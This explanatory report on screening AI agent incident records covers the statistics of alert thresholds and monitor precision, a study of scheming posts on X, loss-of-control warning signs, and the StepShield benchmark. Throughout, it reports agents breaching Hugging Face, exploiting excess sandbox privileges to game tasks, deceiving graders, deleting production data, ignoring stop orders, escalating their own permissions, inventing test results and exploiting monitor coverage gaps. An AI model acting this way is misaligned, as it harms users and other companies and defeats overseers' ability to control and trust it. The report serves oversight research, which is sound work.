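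Mengesha and colleagues' framework classifies trends, for instance as "escalating" or "mitigating", not types of agent behaviour. But before estimating a trend, an analyst has to decide which records count as the same kind of case. The framework therefore requires the analyst to specify four things: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which event counts, and over what period. A record is a full match if it fits both the subject and the event, and a partial match if the coder can't tell whether it fits one of them.

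Mengesha and colleagues tested how consistently people apply these definitions. Three people coded records about injuries or property damage involving autonomous vehicles, and four coded records about chatbots and self-harm. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agreed. The average kappa between pairs of people judging whether a record was a full match was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.56 means that two coders agree on 78% of records.

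The coders agreed fairly well on whether the relevant event had occurred, with averages of 0.80 and 0.87. They agreed less on whether the record concerned the right subject, with averages of 0.67 for vehicles and 0.51 for chatbots. The chatbot question was limited to conversations with US users, and news reports may not always make a user's location clear. For agents, coders would similarly have to decide whether a system was really an agent, or whether the agent or its user caused the event.

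A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with the human coders on full matches slightly more than the coders agreed with one another, averaging 0.69 and 0.81. But for the vehicle records, its agreement with them on whether the relevant event had occurred was only 0.51. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it involved so few people, and they suspect that one perfect score resulted from a coder seeing the model's labels. The results support using a model to propose groups but not to confirm them.

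### Why no single organisation sees everything

Sidhu and colleagues argue that the signs of an incident are spread across AI developers, cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model. No single organisation can see all of them, so reliable detection requires several organisations to monitor and share what they find. The paper leaves open how these organisations should divide the responsibility.

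According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from AI firms. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October 2026, agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation. The three events involved a company called Trajectory Labs, and the agents accessed no private data. To reconstruct a case like this, investigators need records from both the website's owner and the evaluator.

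The argument applies less well to the four signals at OpenAI, which the company could have connected without outside help. Sharing between organisations would not have fixed its failure to do so, though it might have shortened the time between Hugging Face's announcement and the match of 20 July.

### Obstacles to sharing

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle because an agent's logs can contain customers' data, working passwords and details of unfixed flaws. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

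Companies can sometimes find matching records without showing each other the data. Each company runs its credentials through a hash function, which turns text into a code that is practically impossible to reverse directly, and they compare the codes. Identical codes mean that both companies hold the same credential. This is safe for long random passwords but not for ordinary internet addresses, because the older, still common format (IPv4) has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A computer can hash them all and find the address that produced a given code.

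Companies also worry that what they share will be used against them in court. On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some sharing of information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December. Contracts can help where a supplier holds the evidence. Participants in NIST's May workshop called for contracts that give customers audit rights and require vendors to preserve evidence and report incidents, as ExecutiveGov reports.

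Incompatible formats can also make records hard to link. The European Commission's form identifies a product by its database ID, serial number and software version, whereas the OECD's framework focuses more on how the system was used and how autonomous it was. Two accurate reports of one event could therefore have few details in common. The SC Media commentary *Defend AI together, or fail alone* warns that repeated failures are much harder to spot when every company describes them differently. It also recommends saving copies of any outside web pages that an agent read, because those pages may change before investigators see them.

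The Eurasia Review article proposes a portable record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. This record would help people understand a near miss at another company. It would not have been enough to make the match of 20 July, which depended on credentials, an account and a hostname. A shared format therefore also needs a protected section for technical identifiers.

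### Sharing bodies in late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, no exchange specifically for agent incidents was publicly known to be operating, although companies may share details privately. The closest plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced in August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). NIST plans a "community of interest" on AI incident management that would include government, industry and researchers.

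On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participating countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wants the pilot to include near misses that existing reporting rules do not cover. Agreeing on categories first makes sense for grouping similar failures, but countries would also need to exchange specific identifiers to discover that they are investigating the same event.

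The US government already runs a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found by AI systems, checks them, removes duplicates and coordinates the repairs. Participation is voluntary, and companies considering it still have to think about liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle could have helped with the flaws in Artifactory, but it is not designed to collect reports of agents leaving one another notes there, which at first they could do without exploiting a flaw.

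## Screening records for recurring behaviour

Once staff have linked records of the same behaviour, they can count them. Some behaviours will recur several times in a month by chance, so staff screen the records by comparing each count with the number they would expect if nothing had changed.

### Counts with known exposure

The expected count is the usual rate multiplied by the exposure, which here is the number of runs. Suppose a company's agents usually try to reach blocked websites in 3 of every 10,000 runs. In a week with 10,000 runs, the company should expect 3 attempts, but its staff find 7.

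If the attempts happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 3, the probabilities of 0 to 6 attempts add up to about 96.6%, so chance alone would produce 7 or more in about 3.4% of weeks. That is rare enough to justify a closer look. If the agents had made 20,000 runs that week, the expected number would have been 6, and chance alone would produce 7 or more in about 39% of such weeks.

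The number of runs is a poor measure of exposure if some runs are much longer than others. Anthropic's four breaches happened in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, which give an agent far more opportunities to misbehave than a two-minute run. Hours of activity or numbers of tool calls may work better. Analysts should also leave out activity that no working monitor covered. If a company monitors half its runs in May and all of them in June, its incident count will roughly double even though the agents behave as before.

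Independence is harder to ensure. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them soon after reading about it on a shared message board, so they can't count as 700 independent events. Smaller clusters distort the results too. Suppose every faulty task leads three agents to try a blocked website. An expected three attempts a week then corresponds to one expected faulty task, and seven or more attempts require at least three faulty tasks. The probability of seven or more attempts in a week is therefore about 8%, more than twice what the Poisson distribution gives for independent attempts. Counting faulty tasks instead of agents avoids this error.

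The gravest behaviours need no statistics. If an agent breaks into another company's server, staff should investigate whatever the expected count was.

### Two hundred categories at once

A screening program usually checks many categories of behaviour. Suppose it checks 200 each week, each with an expected count of 3, and flags any with 7 or more events. Even if nothing has changed, each category has about a 3.4% chance of being flagged, so the program will flag about 7 categories a week. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

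The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false signal in a week below 5% across 200 categories, each category can have only a 0.025% chance of one. For a category with an expected count of 3, this raises the limit from 7 events to 12.

The higher limit makes the program much less sensitive. If the true rate of a behaviour doubles from 3 to 6 a week, a limit of 7 will detect the change in about 39% of weeks, and a limit of 12 in only 2%. The lower limit is usually better for early warning. Seven false signals a week mean reading about fifty records, which a small team can manage, and the following week's data will rule out most of the false signals.

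The team should still record how many categories it checked. A pattern with a 3.4% probability looks striking to an audience that doesn't know the team checked 199 other categories.

### Counts without exposure

Public databases rarely contain exposure, because nobody outside a company knows how many runs its agents made. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with reports of side effects, since they often do not know how many people took a medicine. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares shares of reports. The numbers in this example are invented:

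| | Reports of deleted data | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coding tool | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| All other tools | 40 | 4,000 | 1% |

Deletions make up 6% of the reports on this tool (12 of 200) and 1% of the reports on the others (40 of 4,000), so the ratio is 6.

Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the conventional cut-offs in 2001 for British reports of suspected drug reactions. A signal requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the share were the same for every product, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little less than 5% of the time. In the example, chi-squared is about 35 even after the usual correction for small counts, so the tool meets all three cut-offs. A database of agent failures may need different cut-offs from those chosen for medicines.

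A ratio of 6 compares deletions' share of all reports, so it does not show that the tool is six times as likely to delete data. Suppose the tool made 1 million runs and the other tools made 2 million. The tool then has 12 reported deletions per million runs and the others have 20, so the tool looks safer. Its ratio is high only because users report so few problems with it overall, 200 per million runs compared with 2,000 for the others. If the developer fixed several unrelated faults, the ratio would rise further, because deletions would make up a larger share of the remaining reports.

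The ratio is therefore useful for choosing which records to read first. To estimate the risk, an analyst still needs the number of runs.

### Slow drift

A weekly limit can miss a behaviour that becomes a little more common every week. The cumulative sum, a method that the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries part of each week's excess over into the next:

C = max(0, previous C + this week's count − 3)

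In this invented example, the usual count is 2 a week, the analysts subtract 3, and they investigate when C exceeds 5:

| Week | Count | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

The sum raises an alarm in the fourth week, although no single count has reached a limit of 7. The "max" stops quiet weeks from lowering the sum so far that it could miss a later rise.

The amount that analysts subtract each week should lie between the usual count and the count that would worry them. If they subtract 3 and counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 a week, the sum raises a false alarm about once in 400 weeks. If the mean doubles to 4, the sum takes about 6 weeks on average to detect the change. Raising an alarm whenever a single week's count reaches 7 is worse on both measures, with a false alarm about once in 220 weeks and an average delay of 9 weeks.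 But if the usual count is 3, subtracting 3 leaves no margin, and the sum will raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

The cumulative sum also rises as use grows. A company whose agents make more runs every month should recalculate the subtracted amount from each week's exposure, or the increase in runs alone can trigger the alarm.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

All these calculations require someone to define a category first. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, a program that counted only port scans and stolen passwords would have missed the notes.

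A language model can help find recurring behaviour. It reads each record and describes in one sentence what the agent did, without choosing from a preset list. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and the model proposes a name and definition for each group. A person then reads the records in the group and accepts, corrects or rejects the definition. Finally, analysts apply the definition to records that were not used to create the group, and count the matches.

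The last step guards against a hidden form of multiple testing. Any large collection of records contains some coincidental clusters, and a model that looks for clusters will find them. If analysts test a cluster on the same records in which the model found it, it will almost always look significant. They cannot correct for this because nobody knows how many other clusters the model might have proposed.

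In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used a simpler method on public posts about AI misbehaviour. They asked a model to score the novelty of each behaviour from 0 (AI safety researchers already discuss it widely) to 4 (it challenges their key assumptions). The scores depend on what the model knows about the research, and that knowledge may be out of date. The paper compares a model's scores with those of human reviewers for strength of evidence, but not for novelty.

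Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe several behaviours that they consider new to the research. In one, coding assistants repeatedly released code to live systems after users had forbidden it. The researchers suggest that these assistants may have acquired an implicit goal of writing code and were guarding it. The records show the forbidden releases, but the goal is a hypothesis, so naming the behaviour after it would go beyond the evidence. A category called "released code despite an instruction not to" would let analysts count the behaviour without assuming the explanation.

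Records may contain text that an agent wrote to mislead an automated reader. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to deceive the programs that graded their tasks, though it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The model that groups records should therefore not be able to delete or close them. Analysts should also keep using the same version of the model, because switching versions could create a false trend.

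### Five months of posts on X

*Scheming in the wild* tests how far screening can get without access to company logs. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London wrote it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developers or users intend. They also collect "scheming-related" behaviour, which is misaligned or covert but not necessarily both.

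The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The researchers wanted transcripts because they show what a system wrote or did, while a complaint without one gives only the user's opinion.

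| Step | Method | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords, plus an image or chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap language model with orders to keep borderline cases | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence from 0 to 9; the authors kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software and a review of larger groups combined posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

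The model's scoring instructions were to prefer the lower of two possible scores, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and give little or no weight to jokes, advertising and misbehaviour that a user had deliberately provoked. Cases from experiments did not count as incidents, so the results mostly concern deployed systems.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. A post scores 5 when it contains clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than a mundane error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the post's credibility. Because these incidents make up nearly three-quarters of the total, a slightly stricter model could have counted far fewer.

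Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

Most of the harm in the collection was small or easy to repair. A few cases were worse. In one, Claude Code deleted a company's production systems along with two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the more serious cases just as well as scheming. For someone deciding which permissions to give an agent, the fact that deletions recur matters more than their cause.

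### How well people checked the results

Two expert reviewers scored 52 of the posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Nine language models then scored the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the reviewers' consensus, at 0.77, and was chosen to score the full set.

This does not show that the model judges posts better than people do. A consensus of two reviewers is less erratic than either reviewer alone, so it is easier to agree with. Luck also probably explains part of the winning candidate's lead, since it was the best of nine on 52 posts, and it was not tested on a fresh set.

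A bigger limitation is that the 52 posts were chosen to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts without any, whereas fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts that Claude scored passed. If Claude wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 accepted posts (41%) would be false reports. A test on 52 posts could easily miss an error rate that low. Reading a random sample of the accepted posts would give a much better estimate of how many are genuine.

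Merging duplicates was important because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, in which an agent running on the OpenClaw framework deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored her orders to stop. Counting every post about a viral story can hide a problem with a different product. In the invented coding-tool example, adding 112 such reports to the comparison group would lower the tool's ratio from 6 to 1.6, and its signal would disappear.

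The merging software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then combined groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if they fell within 60 days and had some wording in common. This wrongly combined six deletions by Claude that affected six different users. A review of all groups with three or more posts found the error, and the group was split into six incidents. Pairs of posts were not reviewed in this way. The paper describes the review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it, so it's unclear how much of the checking a person did.

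At least one of the review's corrections created new duplicates by splitting five posts about Replit's coding agent into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The database also appears to be the one deleted in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. These few mistakes hardly change the total of 698, but they show that the study's counts over time partly reflect when people posted about incidents rather than when the incidents happened.

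### What could explain the fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month, from 12 October to 12 November, and 4.9 times as many (319) in the last, from 9 February to 12 March. Chance can't explain the increase, because monthly counts that varied only randomly around 65 would nearly always fall between about 49 and 81, and no plausible amount of clustering would raise them to 319.

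The rise in incidents was not simply due to people posting more about AI. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7 times, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3 times. The share of filtered posts counted as incidents nearly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. A single model scored the posts, so a change of scorer probably doesn't explain the increase either.

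Growth in the use of agents could account for much of the rise. The midpoints of the two months are about four months apart, so use would have had to grow by almost 50% a month to explain all of it. The baselines do not rule this out, because they measure how much people discuss AI, not how often they run agents. Many people were using chatbots long before October 2025, but a chatbot without tools cannot delete a database. If people switched to agents, incidents could multiply while the volume of complaints grew slowly.

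Publicity probably contributed as well. The matplotlib story broke in the last month, and users who read about an agent's misbehaviour may become more likely to take screenshots themselves. The model is instructed to give 0 to a post without a transcript, so if more users attached screenshots, the incident count would rise even if agents behaved as before. This could also explain why the share of posts with good evidence rose.

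New models are a third possible cause. Several came out during the five months, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in November and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenClaw also came out in November. A release can change how agents behave, but it also attracts new users and press coverage, so the three explanations are hard to separate.

The effects of wider use and more frequent reporting also multiply. If agent use tripled and users became 60% more likely to post about a problem, the count would rise to 4.8 times its original level with no change in behaviour. These figures are invented but plausible for a period in which agents were spreading quickly.

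Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about why reported incidents rise by publishing the monthly number of agent runs for each model. Analysts could check whether incidents per run had risen for a model that stayed in use throughout. A rise for an unchanged model would suggest that publicity or riskier uses were responsible, while a jump that appeared only with a new model would suggest that the model was the cause. Developers' own logs would help isolate the effect of publicity, because the software writes them whether or not a user posts about an incident.

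The rise is strong grounds for an investigation, but it does not show that agents became five times as likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute it to some mixture of changes in behaviour, use and reporting, and they acknowledge that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require the total number of interactions. MIT similarly advises users of its incident tracker to treat trends as indicative and look for further evidence, because voluntary reporting biases the sample.

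Like the incident databases, the study is convincing mainly as evidence of which kinds of behaviour occur. It includes cases in which deployed agents got around a block on deleting files, changed their own permissions and invented test results. The study compares its approach with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every Yellow Card, but the reports help regulators decide what to study.

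### Signs that outsiders could look for

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask how people outside AI companies could detect a system that has escaped human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists in areas such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the monitoring of nuclear proliferation.

The paper considers two scenarios. In the first, an agent leaves its environment and acquires computing power or money for itself. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond its intended role. The paper treats the second as more urgent because it requires no new capabilities. Its example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that received a routine repair job in December 2025, then deleted and rebuilt a production environment and caused a 13-hour outage.

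The paper lists 12 observable traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how valuable it would be. These are the five that it rates highly for value:

| Trace | Feasibility | Basis so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users post online | High | Trial by Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Output that far exceeds the task, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | Expert judgement |
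| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | Expert judgement |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | Expert judgement |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of a system on new machines | Low, but high with regulators' access | Expert judgement |

The reasoning behind the third trace is that an agent must call a language model for every step it takes, and only a few cloud companies run the most capable models. Anyone who could see the traffic to those companies might spot an agent that nobody admits to running. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable structural point of detection currently available. But they write that many of the most informative traces, including the logs of these calls, are private. Outsiders would need the cloud companies' help to use the method fully.

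The authors describe their frameworks as exploratory and say they have not validated them against real incidents, because there were no confirmed cases of lost control. They published on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach that provides a rough first test of the frameworks.

Some of the proposals fit the incident well. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to attack another company, mainly to find out how a test's scorer worked, a clear case of great skill applied to a trivial goal. They also made unexpected outside connections, traces of which Hugging Face's investigators found. But traffic to model providers would probably have revealed little, because OpenAI was running the models itself. To validate the proposals, someone would still have to apply them to a large amount of ordinary traffic and count both the false signals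 and the real ones.

Even the transcript method has not yet been shown to give early warning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues showed that they could collect and sort posts, but did not use them to predict or stop a later incident. Their work is also not independent support for *Signals in the Noise*, because Shaffer Shane advised its authors.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting at 0 for normal operation. Level 1 applies when signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Either isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same indicator are enough to reach level 2. Combining findings this way is sensible when each proves little by itself, but only if they come from different data, because two analyses of the same viral post amount to one finding.

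Bollinger and colleagues note that report counts can also mislead because people check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful. Users who stop checking also stop noticing misbehaviour, so reports may fall while the agents behave as badly as before. A company can test for this by having staff review a fixed number of randomly chosen runs each month, however few complaints it receives.

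### A trend in OpenAI's training runs

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used language models to search the reasoning and actions from millions of past training and evaluation runs. Unlike the study of X, this search covered a known number of runs, so OpenAI could calculate rates that neither publicity nor growth in use could distort.

OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Such probing means exploring and exploiting parts of the computer system that the task did not call for, usually because the intended tools were missing or broken. OpenAI shows the increase in a graph but gives no figures in its text.

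Training probably drove the increase. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more system privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time stamp. Training rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

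A cumulative sum suits this kind of change because a behaviour that earns rewards may spread gradually, without a sharp rise in any one week. To use this method, OpenAI would have needed to classify probing during the model's training, when its monitors mainly covered internal coding work.

In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during one training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to pass on, rose sharply. As a hypothetical example, agents might send 100 unauthorised messages per 10,000 runs at both the beginning and the end of training, while the number that share data grows from 2 to 20. A chart of all unauthorised messages would be flat and would not show this increase. Screening should therefore count serious cases separately, although chance variation is more of a problem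 with smaller numbers.

These graphs are weaker evidence for screening than they may appear. OpenAI already knew that the training run it examined had contributed to a dangerous model, and it used a search it had improved after studying the breach. It has not published the same graphs for models that caused no trouble. If probing also rises in most of those models, an increase would be a poor warning of a breach, although OpenAI would still have good reason to fix the broken tasks that reward probing.

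OpenAI does not say when the probing increased, so the increase may not have been visible by 27 June, when staff investigated the port sweep and let the evaluation continue. If it was visible, a chart of the trend could have helped them, because a port sweep is more worrying when the model has also been probing its surroundings increasingly often in unrelated tasks.

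## Setting alert thresholds

Even a clear trend on a chart has no effect until somebody has to respond to it. A threshold fixes the point at which that happens, and companies can base it on four different things:

- a monitor's score, for example when a model that rates each run from 0 to 1 for signs of misbehaviour gives one more than 0.8
- the severity of the behaviour, which staff rank in advance, so that a misplaced file goes into a weekly summary while a stolen password wakes somebody up
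- an accumulated count, such as the third unexplained file in the same shared service within a month
- a single event that always triggers an alert, such as any internet connection from a sandbox that should have none

A score threshold is the easiest to adjust, because changing one number changes how many alerts staff receive. But the monitor may give harmful behaviour a low score because it does not recognise it. A severity threshold depends on how someone first classifies the event. The port sweep of 27 June, for instance, could count as an intrusion or as part of the hacking test. A count threshold can catch behaviour that looks trivial each time, if staff have linked the records.

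Alerts on single events don't require estimating a probability. They work best when the event is easy to detect and rarely has a legitimate cause. OpenAI's agents were meant only to fetch software from Artifactory, and the file of 20 April is the earliest write there in 2026 that OpenAI has confirmed. An alert on any write would have gone off that day, 82 days before the breach, apparently with few false alarms beforehand. The need for this rule is easy to see in hindsight, and a company would need a similar rule for every service its agents can reach. However, agents that are meant to be isolated should be able to reach only a few services.

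### Ten dangerous runs in a million

Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That sounds like a good monitor.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 dangerous runs but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts point to a dangerous run. At ten minutes per alert, reading a day's alerts takes 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

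The share of alerts that are real is called precision. It depends on the base rate b (the share of runs that are dangerous), the share r of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and the share f of harmless runs that it wrongly flags:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When dangerous runs are this rare, precision depends far more on f, the share of harmless runs wrongly flagged, than on r, the share of dangerous runs caught. Catching all 10 dangerous runs would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting f to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%. Such low rates are possible. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised moderate alerts on fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. But a monitor can also raise fewer alerts because it misses more dangerous runs, so this rate is of little use without an estimate of the misses.

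A company can also add a second check, for instance a stronger model that reads the whole run. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reading per day | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours | 1 |
| Monitor and second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 3 hours | 1.9 |

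The second check makes the workload manageable but nearly doubles the number of missed cases. A third check of the same quality would remove almost all the remaining false alerts, but it is not worth adding because it would save less than two hours of reading and miss another 0.8 dangerous runs a day.

The second check will probably perform worse than assumed. The false alerts that reach it are the harmless runs that look most dangerous, so it will clear a smaller share of them than of ordinary runs. A company should therefore test the second check on alerts the monitor has already raised.

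Gaps in coverage lose cases, just as an extra check does, but without reducing anyone's workload much. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI should have monitored from its coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. In the invented example, a gap of that size would leave 7.3 real alerts instead of 8.1.

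### What a miss costs

Whether 1.9 missed runs a day is acceptable depends on the damage they do. Suppose reading an alert costs the company $20, and the company lowers the monitor's threshold. The monitor now catches 95% of dangerous runs but flags 1% of harmless ones. After the second check, staff receive an average of 8.55 real alerts and 100 false ones a day, up from 8.1 and 10.

The extra reading at the lower threshold costs about $1,800 a day and finds an additional 0.45 dangerous runs, or about $4,000 for each one. That is obviously worth it if a typical dangerous run means breaking into another company, but not if it means an afternoon of restoring files.

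The same reasoning applies to a single alert, which is worth reading if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of reading it. At $20 per alert, a 1% probability is enough if a miss would cost more than $2,000, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 is enough if a miss would cost more than $2 million. Since 1 in 100,000 is the base rate in the example, a company facing the larger loss ought to read all million runs, which would take about 21,000 people. In practice, the number of reviewers limits how many alerts can be read, so they should start with those where probability multiplied by cost is highest. These are not always the alerts with the highest scores.

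A single threshold for everything an agent does will therefore be too low for some actions and too high for others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose 13 authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, bases the need for real-time monitoring on three factors:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high if the agent can read financial data or change critical code, and low if it schedules meetings.
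- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

An agent's affordances overlap with its autonomy, but they depend on how developers built it rather than how closely anyone supervises it. In the arithmetic above, high stakes and irreversible actions make a missed failure more harmful, and broad affordances make failures more likely and harder to recognise. An agent that can send payments therefore needs a lower alert threshold than one that drafts a website.

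Partnership on AI classifies work in a sandbox or test environment as reversible. The attack on Hugging Face started in a sandbox, so this is true only as long as the sandbox contains the agent. A company can set a high alert threshold for mistakes inside the sandbox, but it needs a very low one for any sign that an agent is trying to get out.

The right threshold also depends on the response it triggers. Asking a user to confirm a deletion takes a few seconds, so software can do it even when the deletion is probably harmless. Stopping a training run or waking three teams at night is much more disruptive and requires stronger evidence. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, each tied to a different response.

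### Early enough to intervene

An accurate alert can still come too late, as it would have done at PocketOS unless it had arrived within nine seconds.

Most tests of monitors score only whether the monitor flagged a run. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also measures when the monitor flagged it. The dataset contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, averaging about 13 steps each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated the runs from 127 incident patterns, which the researchers took from security databases, the AI Incident Database and agents they had monitored at work. In each rogue run, the agent breaks the limits of its task, for example by stealing data or deleting files. Human annotators checked the step at which it first does so.

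The main measure is the early intervention rate. It is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alert comes at the first rogue step or within the next three steps. An earlier alert earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The researchers tested four detectors on 108 rogue runs and 108 matching clean ones, none of them used in developing the detectors:

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate |
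|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 categories of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| A language model, GPT-4.1 mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Text patterns, with the model for uncertain cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |

The text patterns flagged most of the rogue runs, but usually because they matched harmless code. On average, their first alert came five steps before the agent misbehaved. Picking a step at random would have given an early intervention rate of 0.24. The language model flagged about 85% of all rogue runs in time, and the text patterns about 20% (the first column multiplied by the last).

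The combined detector did worse than the language model on its own. Its text patterns could classify a case as harmless or rogue without running the model, so the model had no chance to correct their mistakes. In the invented example above, the first monitor only chooses which runs the second check will read. That design is better, although it can still miss a dangerous run if the first monitor doesn't select it.

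In the larger test set of 7,935 runs, 8.1% are rogue. Felicia and colleagues calculate that at this rate, about 60% of the language model's alerts would be real, compared with 9% of those from the text patterns. Few companies should expect such a high rate of rogue runs. If 10 out of a million runs a day were dangerous, the same language model would raise about 56,000 false alerts a day, and only about 1 alert in 5,900 would be real.

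The test is also too small to identify a monitor that would work at such a low base rate. The language model wrongly flagged 6 of the 108 clean runs (5.6%). To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of clean runs, testers need about 3,000 clean runs with no flags.

Timing was worst for privilege escalation, in which an agent gives itself more access than it should have, as agents did at OpenAI in June. The language model's early intervention rate was 0.72 for privilege escalation and 1.00 for destructive actions. But each category had only about 18 rogue runs, and a perfect result on 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of around 85%. The three-step window is also too generous for deletions, because an alert one step after the deletion counts as early even though the data is gone. The researchers assume that the monitor sees each action before it runs, so in practice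 the software would have to hold each deletion until the monitor approves it.

Felicia and colleagues' results are too narrow to support their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. The rules they tested apply to an agent's individual steps, and rules on a network gateway's log could do much better at detecting a connection that should never happen. The runs are also tidier than real logs, and models much weaker than today's wrote them. Still, the large gap in timing between the two kinds of detector is unlikely to be a fluke, and a company that tested only whether its monitor flagged each run would underestimate that gap.

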